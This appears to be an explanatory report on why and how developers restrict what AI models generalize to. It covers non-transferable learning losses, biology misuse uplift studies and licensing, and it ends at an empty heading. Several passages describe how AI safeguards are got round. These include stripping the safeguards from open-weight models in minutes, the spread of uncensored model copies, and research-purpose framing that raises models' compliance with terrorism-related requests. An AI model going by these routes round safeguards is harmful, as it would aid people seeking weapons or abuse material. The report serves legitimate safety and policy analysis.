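# Why restrict what an AI model can generalize to: misuse, alignment, privacy and intellectual property

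## What it means to restrict a model's generalization

Generalization, in machine learning, is a trained model's ability to perform well on inputs or tasks that were not in its training data. Researchers nearly always want more of it. A model that handled only the examples it had already seen would be little better than a lookup table, and much of the commercial value of modern systems comes from how broadly they generalize. But broad generalization also allows uses that a model's makers did not choose. A model that answers chemistry questions for students also answers them for someone planning a poisoning, and a classifier licensed to one customer may work just as well for a company without a license. A smaller line of research therefore tries to limit generalization on purpose. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explicitly presents this goal as a reversal of the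 field's usual practice, and aims for a model that is competent only within a narrow, clearly defined area. Research on aligning chatbots, removing private data from models and protecting artists from imitation often faces the same problem but uses different terms for it.

### One hospital's classifier

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on chest X-rays from Hospital A and licenses it only to that hospital. For each scan, the classifier outputs a score for several findings, such as pneumonia or edema (fluid in the lungs), and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. Before licensing it, the company tests the classifier on Hospital A scans that it kept out of training. Good results on these scans show the mildest kind of generalization, to new patients scanned by the same staff on the same machines.

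A domain is a body of data with a common origin, or a task. Hospital A's scans are the source domain, where the model should work well. Scans from other hospitals are the restricted domain, where the company wants it to work badly or not at all. (Many papers say "target domain" for the restricted one. This invites confusion, because in ordinary transfer learning the target is the place where researchers want the model to succeed.)

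Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and labelling habits. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and it often worsens performance without anyone intending it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The NIH model scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Neither model did significantly worse at a third site, in Indiana, than at its original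 site, but that test was weak because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia.

Distribution shift would be a bad way for the company to enforce a licence on a medical product. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH scans and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of the two, a standard convolutional network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford. On those shared with Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Vietnamese labels were cleaner. But the network's thresholds failed. At Stanford it caught 0.8% of edema cases, against 42.4% at NIH, although it still ranked edema patients with an AUC above 0.82. Someone at Stanford with a modest set of labelled scans could probably reset the threshold and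 recover much of the performance. Distribution shift therefore stops careless users only some of the time, and it does so through errors that look as confident as correct answers.

Companies seldom train such a classifier from scratch. Zech and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs, and continued training it on X-rays. The long, general first stage is called pretraining, and the shorter, more specific second stage is called fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune because it takes fewer resources than training a new model. According to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, pretrained models for tissue slides can adapt to a new task with far fewer labelled examples than models trained from scratch need.

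Further training is also the obvious way around a restriction. Hospital B can continue training the company's classifier on its own labelled scans if it has the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Microsoft, Google and Meta have released weights for image models, some of them medical, and *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) uses several of these models, including RAD-DINO, MedSigLIP and DINOv3.

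### The two-term objective

To build a restriction into the weights themselves, the basic recipe adds one term to ordinary training. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field, write it in a general form, which with slightly different letters is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

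Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a scan and $y$ is its correct label. $S$ is the source domain and $R$ is the restricted one. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a domain. The source term is ordinary supervised training, and it falls as the classifier improves on Hospital A's scans. The restricted term has a minus sign, so the whole expression also falls as the classifier gets worse on everyone else's scans. The developer chooses the positive number $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the two terms relative to each other.

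Suppose one version of the classifier has a loss of 0.30 at Hospital A and 0.40 elsewhere, and another has 0.35 at Hospital A and 2.00 elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.10 and −0.65, so training favours the second version, which is slightly worse at Hospital A and much worse elsewhere. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the totals are 0.296 and 0.33, so training favours the first version, the ordinary classifier.

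Subtracting the restricted-domain loss causes two problems. First, the usual losses have no upper limit, so a model can keep lowering the total by becoming more confidently wrong in the restricted domain, at the expense of the source domain. Wang and colleagues cap that part of their loss for this reason. Second, on a yes-or-no question, a classifier that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because Hospital B can flip the answers. Useless output should look like guessing, so some of the methods that Hong and colleagues review train the model to spread probability evenly over all possible answers instead of maximizing its loss in the restricted domain.

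To make the classifier perform badly on Hospital B's scans, the company needs some of those scans and, in most methods, their labels. The survey calls this the target-specified setting. A company that has no such scans, or wants to shut out every hospital but one, works in the source-only setting, where it distorts Hospital A's images or generates synthetic variants and treats these as the restricted domain. How well the restriction holds at a real hospital depends on how closely the real differences between the hospitals' scans resemble the artificial ones.

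Machine unlearning has a related but different aim, which is to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data. Hospital B's scans were never in the original classifier's training data, so there is nothing to unlearn. The company wants to limit how far the classifier generalizes from what it learned from Hospital A.

This works only if scans carry some trace of where they came from, and they often do. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten pretrained models for tissue slides and found traces of the medical centre in all of them. A simple classifier using one model's internal representations picked the right centre out of five 99.3%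 of the time and the right cancer type 83% of the time. These traces are a defect in a diagnostic tool that is meant to be dependable, but a seller can use them to build a restricted product.

Some domains can be harder to distinguish than others. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier using the representations of chest X-ray models identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner 85.7% of the time, but which of 37 institutions the image came from only 46.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common institution would have been right 20.3% of the time. A network trained to identify institutions might do better, but two hospitals with the same equipment may still be hard to separate. When domains are hard to separate, a restriction either fails to block some use outside the permitted domain or worsens the model's performance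 within it.

### Capability, disposition and access

The NIH network hardly ever flagged edema at Stanford, but it could still rank it. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance, and *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies the distinction to machine learning. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. "Directed" implies nothing about minds. They test for it by changing the input. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If a user tells a chatbot to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that the chatbot can add. An evaluation can also miss a capability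 that a model has. A chatbot that refuses a request under normal prompting, but complies under a prompt designed to get round its training, had the capability all along.

A disposition, which evaluators usually call a "propensity", is what a model tends to do when asked. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe the difference between propensity and capability mathematically. In their formulation, more capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong, so success peaks within a band and falls on either side. When they shifted the propensities of six families of language models, propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The band matters for restriction because a classifier that is too ready to reject foreign scans will also reject Hospital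 A's more unusual patients. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability was largely decoupled from its tendency to act safely under pressure.

Restricting access limits who can use a model and doesn't require changing its weights. The company can run the classifier on its own servers and give Hospital A a login, or encrypt the weights and hand over a key. Harding and Sharadin treat such arrangements, and the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, as external to the model. Wang and colleagues object that a key controls who can run a model but not what data they run it on. Hospital A could use a valid login to read scans for the whole region. Wang and colleagues propose applicability authorization, which ties the model to certain data. They suggest that a company such as Meta could use it to keep a recommendation system built on adults' data from working on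 teenagers.

The company could restrict Hospital B's use of the classifier in three ways. It could limit access by not giving Hospital B a login. It could limit disposition by making the classifier return "unsupported scan" for Hospital B's images, even though its weights still hold everything needed to read them. Or it could limit capability, so that neither changing the threshold nor a modest amount of retraining would produce useful readings of those images.

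Including retraining stretches the philosophers' definition, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a fine-tuned copy is strictly another model. The wider sense is more useful here because people who want to get round a restriction will retrain the model. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI, similarly treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of one model, and risk assessments must cover versions with few or no safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code also asks providers to consider propensities and "affordances" (roughly, the opportunities for action that a deployment gives a model) as well as capabilities.

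In practice, the difference between limiting a capability and limiting a disposition is how much work it takes to get the behaviour back. The clearest way to limit a capability is to stop it forming by removing harmful material from the data before pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls such techniques promising, but adds that they seem to work better against complex skills, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text, and that developers can hardly be sure they have removed everything. When a developer restricts a finished model, nobody knows whether the restriction has limited a capability or a disposition until someone tries to undo it.

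### The four motives

Hong and colleagues give their reasons for restricting generalization in one sentence, where they write that unconstrained generalization raises issues of "model ethic", safety alignment, and "model privacy and intellectual property", among others. They don't define these terms or argue for these reasons. Their applications cover the ownership and licensing of models and the defence of chatbots against harmful fine-tuning, but they give no worked case for ethics or privacy. These omissions are forgivable in a survey of methods, but the terms need definitions before anyone can weigh the reasons.

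From here on, "model ethics" means preventing misuse, where people use a model's general abilities for harmful or unethical ends, though the term can also cover much else, including fairness and transparency. Safety alignment means that the model's own behaviour matches what its developers intend, including in situations that training did not cover. For alignment, the survey cites, among other works, the best-known paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The two motives overlap when a chatbot helps a criminal, but misuse involves someone who wants the harm, whereas a misaligned model can do damage that nobody wanted.

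"Model privacy" can mean keeping the model secret or protecting the people whose data went into it. The survey more likely means secrecy, because it pairs the phrase with intellectual property and supports both with the same citations, which include surveys of how to protect models as property. Since secrecy protects an owner's asset, this report treats it as part of intellectual property and uses "privacy" only for the privacy of people, such as the patients whose scans trained the classifier. Privacy covers both what a model has stored about them and what it can infer. The company that built the classifier and the writers and artists whose work a model can reproduce or imitate are both holders of intellectual property, but they have different complaints.

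| Motive | Who is protected | From whom | What must not generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse ("model ethics") | People whom a harmful use would hurt | Users and operators who put the model to that use | Skills learned for legitimate tasks, to harmful ones |
| Safety alignment | Users, developers and bystanders | The model's own unintended behaviour | Unwanted lessons from training, to new situations |
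| Privacy | People whose data or traits a model can reveal | Anyone who can query or inspect the model | Stored or inferred facts about individuals, to the model's outputs |
| Intellectual property | Model owners; writers and artists | Unlicensed users, copiers and imitators | A model's performance, to unlicensed data or copied models; a creator's work, to imitations |

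## Harmful and unethical uses of general models

The main argument about misuse is that people who want a model for a harmful purpose seldom have the data and computers to train one from scratch, but they can adapt a general model that has already learned most of what they need. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) warn that pretrained models are also easier to abuse because fine-tuning them takes few resources. Their examples are classifiers that guess people's sexual orientation and image generators that produce sexually explicit or violent pictures.

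A classifier shows where the saving comes from. Most of the network, called the backbone, turns a photograph $x$ into a long list of numbers $z(x)$, known as a representation. A small final layer turns this list into an answer. To add a new yes-or-no question, a user can leave the backbone alone and fit only a new final layer:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot z(x)+b\big)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the list has 2,000 numbers, the user has 2,001 values to learn, while the backbone may contain tens of millions that someone else has already paid to train. Retraining the whole network usually works better, and it also starts from those trained values. The arithmetic is the same whether the user wants to predict if a photo contains a dog or if the man in it is gay.

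Similarly, an image generator that can draw people and places needs to learn little more to draw them in sexual or violent scenes. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that less than $100 of fine-tuning would restore skills with viral proteins that filtering had kept out. A chatbot may need no further training to be misused if it doesn't refuse a harmful request.

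### Wrong for anyone, or dangerous in a few hands

One objection to misuse is that some tasks are wrong whoever performs them. Guessing strangers' sexual orientation from their faces is a good candidate, however accurate the guesses are, because a correct guess exposes someone who chose not to tell and a wrong one can get a person harassed or arrested. Making sexual images of children is a clearer case. A restriction built into the model's weights suits such tasks, because the developer doesn't need to know who the user is, and blocking the tasks for everyone takes almost nothing away from honest users.

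Drawing the boundary is harder. Deng and colleagues would restrict "well-recognized unethical applications", but their examples of unsafe content include political images as well as sexual and violent ones, and satirists and newspapers have legitimate uses for political images. When a sexual image of an adult is wrong, the reason is usually that the person did not consent, which can't be seen in the image. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI to make intimate images without consent is well documented, though systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited. To prevent this use by changing the model's weights, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to make either sexual images or images of identifiable people, and both restrictions would block images that the moral objection doesn't cover.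 Most methods also need samples from the restricted domain, which is a problem for sexual images of children because possessing them is a crime in many countries.

The other claim is that some knowledge is useful to many people and dangerous in the hands of a few. Biology is the standard example. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organization RAND, explains that the understanding a model needs for diagnostics or drug discovery could also help someone design a pathogen. She distinguishes three dangers. A model could lower the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon, help someone get around the controls on materials, or help design an agent that doesn't exist in nature. A restriction on everyone would also stop vaccine makers, so Guerra said in an interview with RAND that she prefers managed access, in which someone checks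 who the legitimate users are and gives them the best tools, much as researchers already get access to human genome data.

Telling legitimate users from dangerous ones is difficult even for a company that can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases involving biology. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work might help scientists recognize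 a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create one. In another case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. This link worried the company more than the science did, and a model given only the text of a request cannot check for it.

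Models put a lot of weight on what users say about themselves, even though anyone can claim to be a researcher. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 pilot in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. When the testers kept the technical content the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42%.

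The first claim supports limiting a capability for everyone, and the second supports limiting access through identity checks outside the model. Developers of open-weight models can't use the second approach, because everyone downloads the same file. They have to either include the dangerous knowledge for everyone or withhold it from everyone, including the vaccine researcher.

RAND (2026) argues that losing access to information and materials may stop a lone individual, whereas higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught are more likely to deter a well-funded group or a state. So the case for restricting models in biology depends largely on how much a model can help people with little money or training.

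### How much models help novices

RAND's *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack* (2024) describes an early test in which experts posing as attackers planned biological attacks, some with language models and some without. The two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability, and the models' output generally matched information already on the internet. Bengio and colleagues report, however, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

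*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomized trial whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work, rather than plan an attack. (This Hong is not the one who surveyed non-transferable learning.) The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They had no protocol and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google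 and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This result alone is little evidence of whether models help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

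The smaller outcomes are more informative, and they suggest that the model helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which itself deserves little weight.

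In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score, though that comparison is somewhat unreliable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

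The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer AI can't explain the gap between their results. The type of task probably explains much of it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to handle a flask of cells better than text does. Poor use of the models may explain some of the rest. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. The models also made mistakes, and frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task.

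Hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than this suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier, and they point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes hands-on skill. But the same people did badly at DNA assembly and virus production, so hands-on skill is still a barrier for at least part of the work.

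Both studies are now more than a year out of date. The laboratory participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer work has mostly tested models instead of people. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialized biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The 1.4 figure is an imprecise estimate for 2025, and the figure for 2026 could be higher.

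### Open-weight models in the worst case

The developer of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after an attacker retrains it. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking contests. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" capability level in its risk framework for both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

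This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses, because it measures what the model can do, not what it is willing to do. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and comparing a new model with the open models already available means the standard shifts with each release. Ten releases in a row could each add a little to the one before, and all would pass. Even so, few developers seem to do anything as careful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

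The reassuring part of OpenAI's finding is also dated. In her interview with RAND, Guerra says a 2026 study by her team found that several open-weight models had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap enough for many capable actors. She gives no scores and names no models, so her account can't show how much open models have improved since gpt-oss.

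Other measurements suggest that the gap between open and closed models depends on the subject. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead, and reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts. In cybersecurity, the gap looked wider in the summer of 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

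### Models that no longer refuse

Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has already modified. In May 2026 the Financial Times investigated these models, in an article that The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of one popular modification tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, though he has an interest in reporting large numbers. In tests by the Financial Times and the security company Alice, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper's staff also removed the safeguards from a Meta model in under ten minutes.

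Independent counts differ because researchers count different things. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models under the best-known label for this kind of modification in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the number had passed 8,000 by autumn. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and found 12,360 repositories on the site connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend such a model.

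Download counts are a poor guide to harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier count, found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, but the tenth most popular alone had more than 2.5 million, so the typical model must have far fewer than the average. The models run on private computers, so what people do with them is mostly unknown. WXXI News describes a few cases of misuse: people making pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who said he had researched explosives for an attack, and a forum user looking for help with scam calls. It also reports legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of possible attacks. These examples show that misuse happens, but not how common it is.

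### The objection that the information is available anyway

The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, compares AI models to search engines because they process and retrieve information, and says criminals use them as they use other tools. If a textbook or website already contains the dangerous facts, restricting a model would inconvenience honest users and protect nobody. RAND's 2024 result fits this view. The laboratory trial partly fits it too, since people with only the internet finished the core tasks about as often as people with models.

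The objection doesn't apply to the first kind of misuse, because the model itself produces the harm and there is no earlier source for it. Nobody can look up a stranger's sexual orientation in a textbook, and a fake nude picture of a particular schoolgirl doesn't exist until someone makes it.

For dangerous knowledge, the usual reply is that a model reduces the skill and time a person needs. The computer study strongly supports this, because both groups had the internet and the group with models did about four times as well. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find for each request in a comparable time, then graded the difference between that and a model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the search found.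 Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. One such answer was enough to count a model, and two of the 27 were versions without safeguards, so the test shows that models can exceed a search, but not how often they do. The researchers also graded only text, and the laboratory trial suggests that many novices fail when they try to follow the instructions.

Guerra makes a related point about the rest of the route. An attacker has to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and information from a model is one small step in all this. If $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the chances of getting through each stage after passing the one before, the chance of a completed attack is

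$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

With five stages at 10% each, $P$ is 1 in 100,000. Doubling the probability of any one stage doubles $P$ to 2 in 100,000. Having many stages therefore keeps the absolute risk low, but the model's help still raises it unless another stage is completely blocked. The total risk also depends on how many people try, and neither uplift study measured whether a fluent and encouraging chatbot leads more people to try. The equation also shows why other barriers can reduce risk as much as restricting models. Only three of the nine measures in RAND's 2026 strategy restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One of the other six is screening customers who order biological materials.

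Removing public facts from a model's weights achieves little if the user can supply documents that contain them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them well when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer. Expertise is harder to supply, because a novice may not know which paper to look for or why an experiment failed. Human experts search the web for answers in their field better than non-experts do, and the same may be true of models, but the 2026 paper lists this as an open question. If it is true, a model without expertise in biology would still give poor guidance when it had access to the relevant documents. If it isn't, developers who restrict the weights would also need some control over the documents and search tools that people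 connect to the model, which they don't have with an open-weight model.

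## Licensing a model for some uses and not others

A company that sells a trained model to known customers wants them to use it, as long as they pay and stay within the terms. A login or secret key doesn't limit what data paying customers can run the model on, even when the key comes from their own hardware. If the key leaks, it no longer restricts who can use the model either.

Wang and colleagues proposed applicability authorization, which limits the data a model works on instead of who can use it. They give the example of a recommender trained on adults and withheld from teenagers. A teenager could get past a password by borrowing a parent's, but would still get bad recommendations if the model worked only on the behaviour of adults. This example is only a suggestion, since all their experiments used image classifiers. It is probably a hard case, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old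 watch much the same videos, so a model that fails for one will often fail for the other.

Wang and colleagues also wanted to help a model's owner prove a suspicion that a rival's product runs on a copy of the model, which is called ownership verification. They used the same training method, non-transferable learning (NTL), for both purposes.

### How the NTL loss works

The basic recipe for a restriction subtracts the loss in the restricted domain from the loss in the source domain. Wang and colleagues limit how much training can subtract:

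$$L = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_A)$$

$L_S$ is the average loss on source images. $L_A$ is the average loss on an auxiliary domain, which stands in for whatever the owner wants to exclude. The weight $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the earlier formula, and $\beta$ is the cap. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$.

Suppose one version of a classifier has $L_S = 0.10$ and $L_A = 12$, and another has $L_S = 1.5$ and $L_A = 30$. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the first version gives the right answer on source images a probability of about 90%. The second gives it only 22%, which is too low for the model to sell. Without the cap, the totals are 0.10 − 1.2 = −1.10 and 1.5 − 3.0 = −1.50. Training minimizes the total, so it would select the second version. With the cap, training subtracts exactly 1 from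 each loss on source images, so the totals are −0.90 and 0.50, and it would select the first.

The cap takes effect once $L_A$ reaches 10, when the model gives the right answer on an auxiliary image a probability of about 1 in 22,000. After that, the total falls only if the model does better on source images. The exact value of the weight $\alpha$ seems to matter little. When Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.5 for a model that reads handwritten digits, source accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.6%, and accuracy on the restricted digits stayed near 14%.

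This loss still leaves an easy way round the restriction, because training could achieve a low loss by changing little except the classifier's small final layer. Anyone with a few labelled images from the restricted domain could then get a working classifier by fitting a new final layer, which takes little compute. To prevent this, the backbone has to produce different features (the numbers it passes to the final layer) for the two domains.

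Wang and colleagues justify this step with information theory. Let $x$ be an image, $z$ its features, $y$ its label and $n$ the domain it comes from. The mutual information $I(z;n)$ measures how much the features reveal about the domain. Most researchers want it to be zero, so that a model works equally well everywhere, whereas NTL tries to raise it. Features cannot carry more information about the label and the domain together than they carry about the image itself, so

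$$I(z;x)\ \ge\ I(z;n)+I(z;y\mid n)$$

Moving one term across the inequality gives an upper limit of $I(z;x) - I(z;y\mid n)$ for $I(z;n)$. Making the model wrong on auxiliary images lowers $I(z;y\mid n)$, which raises this limit but doesn't necessarily raise $I(z;n)$ itself. The loss therefore needs a term that pushes the features apart directly.

That term is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two clouds of points lie:

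$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_S,z_S')\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_A,z_A')\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(z_S,z_A)\big],\qquad k(u,v)=e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$$

Here $z_S$ and $z_S'$ are the features of two random source images, and $z_A$ and $z_A'$ those of two random auxiliary images. The function $k$ is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two domains produce the same spread of features, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If each domain forms a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, it approaches 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. The full loss multiplies this measure into the part that training subtracts:

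$$L_{\text{NTL}}=L_S-\min(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_A\, L_{\text{dis}}),\qquad L_{\text{dis}}=\min(\beta',\ \alpha'\,\mathrm{MMD})$$

with $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1$. Because the new term multiplies $L_A$, wrong answers earn nothing unless the features also differ. Take the good classifier again, with $L_S = 0.10$ and $L_A = 12$. If the features of the two domains coincide, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is 0 and the total is 0.10, however wrong the auxiliary answers are. If the clusters are fully separate, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.2, training subtracts 0.1 × 12 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the total falls to −0.14. (Wang and colleagues use several versions of $k$ with different widths, so their actual numbers differ.) Their proof that a larger MMD raises $I(z;n)$ assumes that each domain's features lie symmetrically around a centre, which real features need not do. They therefore also estimated $I(z;n)$ during training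 on handwritten digits and found that it did rise.

### Training with and without the restricted data

In target-specified training, samples from the restricted domain serve as the auxiliary domain. Wang and colleagues tried this on five collections of digit images, which include handwriting, digits from envelopes and house numbers from Google Street View. An ordinary classifier trained on one collection, MNIST-M, correctly identified 97.0% of the digits in another, MNIST. NTL cut this to 11.7%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing, and accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. Across all the pairs of digit collections, accuracy in the restricted domain fell by about 80% of its original value.

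An owner without such samples, such as a company that may not collect data on teenagers, has to use source-only training. This method first trains a generator to produce labelled images that resemble the source images. It then moves the generated images to a series of fixed distances from the real ones, again using the MMD, with a penalty that keeps the digits recognizable. Freezing different parts of the generator makes the images move in different directions. The resulting images surround the real ones and serve as the auxiliary domain.

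This worked nearly as well on digits, though less evenly. A model trained on MNIST kept its 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, while its accuracy on the envelope digits fell from 86.4% to 13.8%. But a model trained on computer-made digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST correctly, down from 60.4%. The artificial neighbours evidently did not cover data like MNIST well enough, and an owner with only source data could not detect this gap before customers used the model.

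### Stamping images as authorized or as evidence

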